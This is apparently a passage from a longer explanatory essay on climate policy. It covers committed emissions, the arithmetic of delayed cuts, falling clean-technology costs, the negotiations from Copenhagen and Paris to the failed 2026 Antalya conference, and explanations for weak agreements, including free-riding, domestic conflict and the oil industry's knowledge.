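These totals depend heavily on how long people keep using the equipment. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate of 307 billion tonnes for existing power plants if each runs for 40 years, 98 billion if each runs for 20, and 578 billion if each runs for 60. Halving the assumed life from 40 years to 20 cuts the total by more than half, because a 15-year-old plant then has 5 years left instead of 25, and plants older than 20 are no longer counted. Any estimate of committed emissions is therefore a forecast of how long owners will keep their equipment running. Owners lose the most from closing a plant early if the construction loan is still unpaid. Seto and colleagues report that it could take a carbon tax of up to $100 per tonne to make owners replace coal plants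 early, and more than $1,000 per tonne for petrol cars.

The estimates also leave out everything that burns no fuel itself but affects how much energy people use, such as suburbs and houses, which usually last longer than power plants. A suburb with no railway commits its residents to driving, and a badly insulated house needs more heating for as long as it stands.

The Global Carbon Project estimates that, from January 2026, people could emit another 170 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. For the same chance, the budget is 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The 2019 estimate of 658 billion tonnes of committed emissions is out of date, because some of that CO2 is already in the air and companies have built more plants. If the figure is still roughly right, running all existing equipment to the end of its normal life would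 emit almost four times the 1.5°C budget but about three fifths of the 2°C budget, so existing equipment alone does not make 2°C unreachable.

### China's coal plants

China built much of this equipment. Its coal power capacity grew from a little over 200 gigawatts in 2000 to nearly 1,100 by 2020. A gigawatt is the capacity of about two ordinary coal units. Tong and colleagues found that China's fossil-fuelled power plants were on average about 11 years old, compared with more than 30 in the United States and Europe. A plant that was 11 years old in 2018 will turn 40 in 2047.

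Seto and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that every 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity commits the world to about 1 billion tonnes of CO2. By that rule, the extra 850 gigawatts will emit about 140 billion tonnes over their lifetimes, more than three years of current global emissions. The total would be closer to 105 billion if the plants last 30 years instead of 40. It would also be lower if they run less. Many of China's coal plants already operate for only about half the hours in a year, and they may become backup for solar and wind power. The Global Carbon Project projects that China's total emissions will fall by 0.9 percent in 2026, though its emissions from coal are still rising slightly.

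Not all of this should be counted as harm from delay. The coal plants supplied the electricity for one of the fastest rises in living standards in history, and China in 2000 had no cheap alternative on that scale. The harm is the difference between what China built and what it would have built under a better climate policy, which is much harder to estimate.

### The arithmetic of delayed cuts

Delay has a second cost that does not depend on who built what. The straight-line phase-out described earlier removes the same number of tonnes every year. Governments more often speak of cutting emissions by a percentage each year, and the sums for that are just as short. If the world emits *E* this year and cuts by a fraction *r* every year, its future emissions are *E* + *E*(1 − *r*) + *E*(1 − *r*)² and so on, which add up to *E*/*r*. To stay within a carbon budget *B*, the world therefore needs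 *r* = *E*/*B*. If it first emits *E* for another *T* years, it needs

*r* = *E*/(*B* − *E* × *T*).

With emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year and a budget of 1,000 billion, the required cuts are:

| Years of waiting | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Yearly cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 5 | 800 | 5% |
| 10 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 400 | 10% |
| 20 | 200 | 20% |
| 25 | 0 | Impossible |

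The first five years of waiting add one percentage point to the required yearly cut in emissions, while waiting from year 15 to year 20 adds ten. A government that judges from the first few years will badly underestimate how much further delay increases the required cut.

These figures are close to the real ones for 2°C. World emissions in 2025, including land use, were 42.8 billion tonnes. From that level, an even chance of staying below 2°C required cuts of about 4.1 percent a year from the start of 2026. The same chance required cuts of 8.2 percent a year for 1.7°C and 25 percent for 1.5°C. Fossil CO2 emissions fell 5.2 percent in 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy to slow the COVID-19 pandemic, and rose 4.9 percent the next year.

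The same formula gives a rough estimate of the cuts an earlier start would have required. People emitted about 1,200 billion tonnes between the end of 1992 and the end of 2025, assuming land use contributed 5 billion a year. Adding the 1,055 billion that remained gives a 2°C budget of about 2,250 billion tonnes at the end of 1992, when yearly emissions were around 27.5 billion. Cuts of about 1.2 percent a year would have been enough to stay within that budget. This calculation uses a temperature limit and a budget that nobody had in 1992. It also assumes that the whole world would have cut emissions, including countries where most people had little or no electricity.

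The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published similar comparisons, which cover all greenhouse gases and show the cuts needed to reach a particular level of emissions in 2030. According to UNEP's *10 things to know about the Emissions Gap 2019* (2019), cuts of 3.3 percent a year from 2010 could have kept the world on course for 1.5°C. Starting in 2020 required cuts of 7.6 percent a year, and starting in 2025 would require 15.5 percent. Galey and Hood (2019), in *Slash emissions now or face climate disaster, UN warns*, reported for AFP that staying on course for 2°C would have required cuts of 0.7 percent a year from 2010.

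UNEP's newest rate, 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, is lower only because the goal has changed. In the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP concludes that the world can no longer stay within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. Its new scenario lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, around the middle of the century according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). To have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, people would then have to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air. Nobody knows whether they can, and the Global Carbon Project calculates that machines and other new removal methods currently offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions each year. Because of the delay, the world can no longer meet its original goal, even if prices fall later.

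### Did waiting make action cheaper?

People who favoured waiting in the 1990s correctly expected clean technology to get cheaper. According to the IPCC, the unit costs of solar power and lithium-ion batteries each fell by 85 percent between 2010 and 2019, and the unit cost of wind power fell by 55 percent. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found in 2018 that the cost of solar modules fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. A government that had tried to replace its coal plants with solar panels in 1992 would have paid many times what the same panels cost today.

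As the IPCC noted in the 1990s, the fall in prices supports waiting only if it would have happened anyway. Prices may instead have fallen as manufacturers gained experience, by a certain percentage each time cumulative production doubled. For solar modules, the drop has been about 20 percent per doubling.

The price record alone cannot show whether time or experience made solar panels cheaper. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, the price falls by about 7 percent a year, which looks the same as a steady decline caused by time alone, so researchers have to look at what changed inside the factories. Kavlak and colleagues divided the fall in module costs among causes such as more efficient cells, cheaper silicon and bigger plants. They attributed about 60 percent of the fall to activity that growing markets encouraged, including private research,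 larger factories and production experience. Public research was more important in the early decades and factory size after 2001. The 60 percent is probably an upper limit on climate policy's share, since some early buyers wanted panels for satellites, telephone relays and remote houses.

Much of the later demand came from Germany. A law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity for 20 years at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, and the companies passed the cost on to their customers. In some years Germany installed around half of the world's new panels. Chinese manufacturers built large factories to meet this demand, and prices fell for buyers everywhere. German households paid for a benefit that went mostly to other countries, which is the opposite of free-riding. Germany's early purchases are part of the reason panels are now cheap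 enough to make waiting seem justified.

Batteries better support the case for waiting. Makers of laptops and mobile phones paid for much of the early development of lithium-ion batteries, for reasons unrelated to the climate. In a 2021 study, Trancik and two other colleagues traced more than half of the fall in lithium-ion costs between the late 1990s and early 2010s to research, mainly in chemistry and materials. Some of the gain from waiting therefore came without spending on climate policy.

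The evidence supports the economists' advice from the 1990s to delay plant closures but not research. It also suggests that governments should have started paying for early markets right away, but most governments delayed all three.

*Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, equal to more than a quarter of that year's fossil CO2 emissions. But world energy demand is still growing, and solar power, wind power and electric vehicles meet only about two thirds of the increase, according to the Global Carbon Project. These technologies mostly compete with new fossil equipment. To bring emissions down quickly, they also have to displace existing plants, which is harder because the owners have already paid for them.

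No one has calculated whether the fall in prices outweighs the steeper cuts that delay has made necessary. It may well do so for electricity, at least where coal plants are old. It is less likely to for steel, cement and aviation, where clean alternatives are still expensive. The calculation would also have to include the damage from the extra warming, which cheaper equipment does not undo.

### What an early treaty could have prevented

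A binding treaty in 1992 would almost certainly have limited only the industrialised countries, as Kyoto later did. Beynon and colleagues calculate that Annex I countries produced 46 to 48 percent of the world's CO2 between 1990 and 2024, excluding land use. Applying that share to the 1,000 billion tonnes emitted since the convention gives about 470 billion tonnes.

The direct effect of a treaty would have depended on how far it reduced those emissions below their actual path. If it had lowered them by 10 percent on average over the whole period, the world would have emitted 47 billion tonnes less, about one year of current emissions, and avoided 0.02°C of warming. An average reduction of 30 percent would have prevented about 140 billion tonnes of emissions and 0.06°C of warming, but it would have required far stricter limits than any government proposed in 1992. The European proposal to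 hold emissions at the 1990 level would have required few cuts from the group as a whole, because industry was collapsing in the former Soviet Union. Some production would probably also have moved to countries without limits.

A treaty of this kind would have prevented even less of the lock-in that remains today, because most of the young coal plants are in countries whose emissions it would not have limited. In the 2019 estimate, China accounted for 41 percent of committed emissions, the United States for 9 percent and the European Union for 7 percent.

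Early limits might have done more through technology, by creating a large market for solar panels in the 1990s and making solar power cheaper sooner. This probably would not have stopped China's coal boom, because solar power was still at such an early stage when the boom began. The world had installed only a little over 1 gigawatt by 2000, and about 40 by 2010. Even if an early treaty had brought the market forward by ten years, Chinese planners in 2000 would have faced the solar prices of 2010, and China was still building coal plants quickly at those prices. By 2010, they would have faced the prices of 2020, when solar power was often cheaper than a new coal plant. An early treaty could therefore plausibly have prevented many of the coal plants that China and India built after 2010, but probably not the ones built in the decade before.

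## 2009 to 2026: voluntary pledges from Copenhagen to Antalya

Kyoto's targets ran only until 2012, and governments planned to agree on a successor in Copenhagen in December 2009. Scientific doubt was a much weaker reason for delay than in 1992. In 2007 the IPCC had concluded that there was a more than 90 percent chance that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. More than 100 presidents and prime ministers came to Copenhagen, but they left without a treaty.

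### The failure at Copenhagen

Governments disagreed mainly about which countries a treaty should bind. Developing countries wanted industrialised states to accept a second round of Kyoto targets. The United States refused to join Kyoto and wanted a single agreement that also covered China. President Barack Obama offered to cut US emissions by about 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020, but the offer depended on a bill that had narrowly passed the House of Representatives and never reached a vote in the Senate. China offered to reduce its CO2 emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent over the same period. Its total emissions could still rise under that promise, and it resisted outside checks on its figures.

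On the last day, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of a three-page text, the Copenhagen Accord. In it they recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C and invited each country to list its own target or plans in an annex. Rich countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others protested that a small group had drafted the accord in private, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

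Countries that produced about four fifths of the world's emissions sent in pledges anyway, mostly within a few months. The 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto produced about a quarter of emissions. Most negotiators concluded that countries would promise something if they could choose what to promise. Japan's "pledge and review" proposal of the early 1990s had been based on the same idea.

Binding targets were losing support. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, and Japan and Russia refused targets for its second period, from 2013 to 2020. The countries that accepted targets, mainly European Union members, produced roughly a seventh of world emissions. The amendment containing these targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. In Durban in 2011, governments had already decided to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all Parties", which ended the Berlin Mandate's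 exemption for developing countries. In Warsaw in 2013, they agreed that each country would determine its own contribution.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. It combines a few procedural duties with emission pledges that countries choose for themselves:

| Subject | What the agreement provides | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pledge | Every member submits a new one every five years | Yes |
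| Content of the pledge | Each country decides, and each pledge should go beyond the last | No fixed standard |
| Keeping the pledge | Members must take measures "with the aim of achieving" it | To try, but not to succeed |
| Reporting | Regular reports on emissions and progress, which experts review | Yes |
| Temperature | Well below 2°C, with efforts to stay below 1.5°C | A shared aim, with no national shares |
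| Breaches | A committee that cannot punish | None beyond cooperating |

The key phrase, "with the aim of", comes from the 1992 convention, where it turned a target into an aim. This time it applied to every country. The US delegation watched such wording closely because Obama intended to join without asking the Senate, which would be safer if the agreement contained no new binding limits on emissions. In the final hours the Americans found that a draft clause said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, where they wanted "should". An official read out the change as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

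The five-year cycle was supposed to make up for the weak first pledges. Two years before each round, governments review their collective progress in a "global stocktake", and each country then prepares a stronger pledge. The stocktake does not assess individual countries, so a government that has promised little can agree that the world must do more.

Governments have not reliably met even their procedural duties under the Paris Agreement, which has no penalty for lateness. Carbon Brief reports that 95 percent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for the third round of pledges. Only 60 had submitted one by the end of that September, according to UN News (2025). About a third still had not done so a year later.

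In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that countries have limited freedom to choose weak pledges. It said each pledge must be capable of contributing to the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, and countries must use due diligence in carrying it out. The opinion is not binding, though national courts may rely on it.

Publishing a pledge does not remove the incentive to free-ride. In the earlier example with ten countries, a country that cut emissions alone would still lose 2, even if it had announced the cut in advance. Pledges can help only indirectly, for example if voters punish a government for breaking its word or if one country's promise persuades another to make its own. Otherwise, a cautious government will promise what it already expects to do. The results partly fit this prediction. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) pointed out that the countries on course to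 meet their pledges have mostly set easy ones. Carbon Brief notes that Russia and Turkey are likely to cut emissions faster than they promised.

### Projected warming before and after Paris

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report estimates how much the world will warm this century. It gives one estimate based on governments' existing policies and another that assumes countries keep their pledges and continue with similar effort afterwards. The figures are generally levels that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below.

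| Date of estimate | Under existing policies | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of Paris, 2015 | Just below 4°C | 3 to 3.5°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Projected warming under existing policies has fallen by more than 1°C since 2015. For comparison, the world had warmed by about 1°C in total by the 2010s. The projection is now lower than the one UNEP made in 2015 for a world where countries kept all their first pledges, so governments as a group are doing better than they originally promised.

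Progress has since slowed or stopped. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) reports that UNEP attributes the higher pledge figure for 2026 to the US withdrawal from Paris and to revised estimates of past emissions, and that the newest pledges made hardly any difference. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's fall in projected warming to a change in method. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* reports that Climate Action Tracker, a separate group of analysts, found no measurable progress for four years in a row, and that almost none of the 40 governments it follows had updated their targets for 2030.

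The pledges are also too weak to meet the agreement's goals. If countries kept them in full, world emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 percent lower than in 2025. According to the UNEP summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, keeping warming below 2°C requires a cut of 24 percent, and the lowest path still available for returning to 1.5°C requires a cut of 45 percent.

It is much harder to say how far Paris itself lowered the projections. UNEP called its role "pivotal", and some evidence supports this. Carbon Brief reports that global greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Governments that had promised to strengthen their plans every five years had a reason to keep passing climate laws, and many set dates for reaching net zero.

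But UNEP is part of the UN system that produced the agreement, and the timing doesn't prove much. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Solar prices were already falling well before then, and cheap panels would have displaced some coal without any treaty. The pandemic also held back emissions for part of the later period. The slowdown also hides large differences between countries. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by 7.2 billion in 124.

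Economists could compare Kyoto's members with countries that had no targets, but they can't do this for Paris because nearly every country joined. The fall of just over 1°C in projected warming is therefore an upper limit on what Paris has achieved so far, and nobody has shown how much of it would have happened anyway. Paris probably caused some of the fall, but saying it caused half or more would be a guess.

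### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, so his successor did not need one to leave. Donald Trump announced a withdrawal in 2017, but under the agreement's notice rules it could not take effect until November 2020. The United States rejoined three months later under Joe Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

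In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 convention, the IPCC and 64 other organisations. According to the National Security Archive, no country had tried to leave the convention before. The United States had helped create both the convention and the IPCC.

Lawyers disagree about whether a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without the Senate's consent. Only members of the UN climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Biden could rejoin Paris with a letter, but if the United States left the convention, a later president might need a two-thirds Senate vote to rejoin it before returning to Paris. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough.

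The US withdrawals damaged Paris less than the US rejection damaged Kyoto, which then could not take effect until Russia joined. No large emitter has followed the United States out of Paris. The agreement demands little of its members, so they don't have much reason to leave, even if the world's second-largest emitter does.

### Antalya: two accounts of a failure

The convention's members held their annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, with Turkey holding the presidency and Australia leading the negotiations. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the longest in the history of the talks. Governments agreed on 36 agenda items, including rules for a climate finance programme and a three-year extension of work on helping workers affected by the move to clean energy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact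 deadlock*. But they did not adopt the main political decision, the Antalya Pact. Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen.

Under the final draft, governments would have reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and aimed to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35 percent by 2035. They would also have expanded carbon capture, which traps CO2 from power plants and factories, to billions of tonnes. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the draft did not explicitly call for a move away from fossil fuels, which all governments had agreed to in Dubai in 2023. The draft pact would not have obliged anyone to burn less coal.

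The European Union refused to endorse the draft. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the result "a step backwards on science and ambition" (The Brussels Times, *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels*, 2026). Britain and several countries highly exposed to climate change also rejected it. Vanuatu's delegates objected to "language that weakens the 1.5 degrees call" (Al-Monitor, *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal*, 2026). On this account, oil producers were to blame. Inquisitr, citing the New York Times, reports that a group led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels.

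In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group often critical of rich countries. In their account, many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact even though it offered them too little money, but the EU threatened to walk out unless the text named a transition away from fossil fuels. Their unnamed sources add that the EU claimed 130 countries supported a plan for that transition, while groups containing more than 100 developing countries did not support it. One delegate called the EU's demand hypocritical because Europe was buying more gas from Africa.

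Sources in the conference presidency gave Hürriyet Daily News a third version, in which Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and the EU then objected to provisions on trade. This is plausible, because developing countries have long complained about the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. But the presidency had its own failure to explain, and its sources were anonymous too. In all the accounts, fossil fuels were central to the dispute and the EU refused the last draft. The accounts differ on whether the EU could have had an acceptable text by conceding something else.

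### Why every country has a veto

Any of these governments could stop the pact because the convention's members decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes only if nobody formally objects. The members never chose this rule; at their first conference in 1995, oil exporters opposed majority voting on important matters, and the members have used draft rules of procedure ever since, without the article on voting. Adopting that article would also require consensus. In Antalya, governments discussed how the UN climate process makes decisions, but they failed to agree and moved the item to the next conference.

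If each of 195 countries independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none would object is about 14 percent (0.99^195). Countries negotiate in groups, which improves the odds, but drafters still have to remove whatever any determined group cannot accept.

The conference president decides whether there is a consensus, so a single country's veto can be overruled. In Cancún in 2010, the conference's Mexican president overruled Bolivia's objection and adopted a package that included much of the Copenhagen Accord, saying that consensus did not give one country a right of veto. It is much harder for a president to overrule Saudi Arabia or the EU.

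Both sides used the veto in Antalya, but blocking a decision leaves existing policies in place, which suits an oil exporter better than a low-lying island. The EU could stop a text it thought too weak, but it could not use its veto to get a stronger one. Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) reports that some people still thought no deal was better than that text. Countries that want more can also act outside the formal talks, without needing anyone else's approval. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 of them signed a separate pledge on the 35 percent electricity goal.

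### Wider agreement, looser duties

Step 3 of the argument from delay holds that firmer science did not bring strong agreement. The main agreements can be set beside what the IPCC had most recently concluded:

| Agreement | Cause of the warming, according to the IPCC | Countries with an emissions aim, target or pledge | Duty to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, 1992 | Possibly natural variability | Industrialised countries | No |
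| Kyoto, 1997 | A "discernible human influence" | 38 industrialised countries | Yes |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Very likely mostly greenhouse gases | Most large emitters | No |
| Paris, 2015 | Extremely likely mostly human | Nearly every country | No |

Governments accepted binding limits only in 1997, when the IPCC's finding was still cautious. As the evidence improved, more countries took part but accepted weaker legal duties. Step 3 is therefore right about legal duties. It is less accurate about aims, because governments named no safe temperature in 1992, chose 2°C around the time of Copenhagen and added 1.5°C in Paris. It also understates what countries did without a legal duty, since projected warming fell the most under the voluntary system. Greater certainty did not guarantee participation. The United States joined the convention when the IPCC could not yet rule out a natural cause for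 the warming. Less than five years after the IPCC called human influence unequivocal, the United States announced that it would leave.

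## Whether waiting caused the weak agreements

Stronger evidence of climate change did not bring stronger legal duties, so something besides scientific doubt probably held governments back. Researchers have blamed uncertainty about where the danger lies, free-riding between countries, domestic conflict over who would pay, and companies that used doubt to protect their business. Better science could have reduced the uncertainty and made doubt less useful as an excuse, but it could not have changed who would pay.

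### Games with a hidden threshold

One kind of uncertainty can ruin cooperation even when everybody wants to avoid a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at a German university into groups of ten for a money game that did not mention the climate. Each player had €11 to spend on chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but they did not have to keep their pledges.

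When players knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss, eight of the ten groups bought enough. In each of the other two, a single player broke a pledge. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups bought only 77 on average, and only one of the ten had any chance of avoiding the loss, a chance of 7 percent. These groups had proposed an average of 166 chips and pledged 158. Governments behaved similarly at Copenhagen, where they recognised a 2°C limit and then pledged too little to meet it.

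The collapse happens because a player who buys another chip pays more than they gain from it. Suppose a group already has 100 chips and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Another chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Including the €0.05 payment, the buyer gains €0.20 but pays €1. The ten players together gain €2, so the group should buy every chip it can, but each player would prefer someone else to pay.

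If the range is narrower, each chip does more to prevent the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that buying the expensive chips can pay for the individual only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. They compared five ranges, with 100 students in each:

| Threshold (chips) | Value to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
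|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

This gives some support to waiting. If scientists could locate a dangerous threshold precisely enough, countries that now free-ride would have a selfish reason to cooperate. Learning more about the size of the damage would not have the same effect, at least in this game.

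The players in these experiments never learned anything new before they paid. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round game in which some players did. Groups of six had to raise an unknown sum between $0 and $240, or each player would lose 90 percent of the money they had left. After round five, some groups learned that the sum was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Groups given the narrower range raised $124 on average, compared with $101 in groups that learned nothing. If the required sum had been $120, its average, seven of the ten groups with the narrower range would have escaped the loss, compared with three of the ten uninformed groups, though this difference could be due to chance. Learning the wider range made little difference.

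However, the groups that received the warning had contributed about as much in the first five rounds as groups that knew the threshold from the start. Each player could pay at most $4 a round, so a group that had given nothing before the warning could have raised only $120 afterwards, too little to be safe. The warning also came as a surprise, and players who expect one may hold back contributions until it arrives.

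Climate scientists are still far from the precision these games seem to require. The IPCC's 2021 range for climate sensitivity, 2.5 to 4°C, extends about 23 percent either side of its midpoint. In the games, the wider warning, which failed to help, extended 30 percent either side, and the narrower one extended 10 percent. There is also no single known temperature at which the climate becomes dangerous. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about such thresholds can never come close to zero. His work with Dannenberg therefore helps explain why uncertainty weakened the climate agreements, but it also gives reason to doubt that waiting would have removed that uncertainty.

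A student with €11 is also a poor model of a government that must answer to coal miners. Governments have sometimes cooperated under great uncertainty. They promised to halve CFCs before anyone had established the cause of the ozone hole, and they accepted binding limits at Kyoto, when the evidence on climate was weaker than it was at Paris. Uncertainty probably made agreement harder, but it was not enough to prevent it.

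### Treaties without penalties

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied what countries will agree to, given that no court or police force can make them join a treaty. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises the prediction that environmental treaties will be "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", meaning that either many countries promise very little or a few promise a lot. The 1992 convention and Paris fit the broad and shallow description. Kyoto was narrower, but not very deep.

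Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that an effective treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, all at once. Negotiators who strengthen a treaty in one of these ways often weaken it in another. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for instance, Canada and Japan feared losing industry to countries without limits. They ratified only after securing generous credit for their forests, which reduced the cuts they had to make.

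Barrett gives the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example of a treaty system that works. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a WTO panel ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Bush had rejected Kyoto two years earlier and faced no comparable penalty.

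Barrett's account explains why the agreements stayed weak regardless of what scientists reported, but it also weakens the case that early action would have worked. A country that acted alone in 1992 would have lost out, just as it would today. An earlier treaty would have needed penalties, but the governments of 1992 wrote a warning against trade restrictions into the convention.

### Winners and losers at home

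In a 2020 article, *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that free-riding gets too much of the blame. If governments mainly feared free-riders, they would cut emissions when others did, relax when others stopped, and do little without a treaty to restrain them. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found that governments often adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, and whether or not such a treaty existed. After Bush abandoned Kyoto, for example, most of the other industrialised countries still ratified it.

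Their alternative explanation is political conflict within each country. Climate policy hurts coal miners, oil companies and heavy industry immediately, while the benefits to everyone else are small and come later. Policy stalls when the losers are well organised and advances again when the government changes or the winners grow stronger. This fits how the United States joined and left the Paris Agreement with each change of party in the White House, even though China had made its own pledge.

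Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected in *Comment* that the tests are not evidence against standard models of free-riding, because those models do not imply that countries copy each other or that they do nothing without a treaty. In the example of ten countries, a country's best choice is to hold back no matter what the others do, so the model predicts no copying. A country that gained more from its own cuts than they cost would make some without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their position in their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

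The objection is right about the models, but it makes the free-riding theory harder to test as well as to refute. Aklin and Mildenberger had conceded in 2020 that milder versions of the theory often predict the same behaviour as domestic conflict does. A coal-state senator who wants to protect miners has reason to say that China must go first, and so does a senator who fears that China will free-ride. Robert Byrd, who co-sponsored the Senate's conditions for Kyoto, represented West Virginia, where coal was a major employer.

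Evidence from pledges does not distinguish between the two explanations either. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas* describes an analysis in which other countries pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for each tonne the United States pledged, and concludes that US policy can prompt cuts elsewhere. But the United States produces a small and shrinking share of world emissions, so the ratio would be high even if every country had chosen its pledge independently.

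Domestic opponents can stop a policy. A US climate bill passed the House in 2009 but later failed. In a 2019 paper, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used lobbying records and share prices to estimate that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

Free-riding and domestic conflict probably strengthen each other. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, describes how the costs of action fall first on fossil fuel producers, which either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. The lobbyists' best argument is that other countries are doing nothing. Each country that gives in to this argument makes it more accurate when lobbyists use it elsewhere.

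### What the oil industry knew

Some of the companies that publicly doubted climate science had good forecasts. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared temperatures with the warming projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had recorded between 1977 and 2003. The company's scientists had calculated some of these projections and copied others from outside researchers. Between 63 and 83 percent of all the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they showed warming of 0.2°C per decade, close to what happened. In October 1997, two months before the Kyoto conference, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that temperatures in the middle of the 21st century would hardly depend on whether governments acted immediately or 20 years later.

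ExxonMobil responded that people who say "Exxon knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". It has also said that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists, many of whom worked and published with its researchers. The company pointed to a New York judge who ruled in its favour in 2019 and praised its staff, but that case was about what it had told investors on the cost of future climate rules, not whether it had misled the public about the science.

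The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group whose members included oil, coal and car companies, had similar advice from its own experts. In a 1995 draft, its technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions on climate was "well established and cannot be denied". They also rejected the sceptics' main theories, but the coalition had that passage removed. William O'Keefe, who had chaired the coalition, told the New York Times in 2009 that its leaders had not known of any difference between its campaign and its advisers' views.

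The coalition lobbied other governments as well as Washington. According to the National Security Archive, US diplomats at the 1996 climate talks in Geneva reported that "industry naysayers" such as the coalition were lobbying sympathetic delegations, including those of Russia and OPEC. In 2001, State Department officials wrote in notes for a meeting with the coalition that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its advice. Officials tend to flatter visiting lobbyists, so the notes are weak evidence of how much influence the coalition had.

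Companies also paid for arguments about cost. In a 2022 article, the historian Benjamin Franta traced two decades of work by economists at Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that the oil industry hired to estimate what climate policies would cost. He concluded that their models exaggerated the costs and ignored the benefits, and that politicians and newspapers often presented the results as independent. This campaign may have done more harm than the one against the science, because opponents could still object to the cost after each new IPCC report. But the industry did not invent the objection, since economists without such clients also found Kyoto expensive for the United States.

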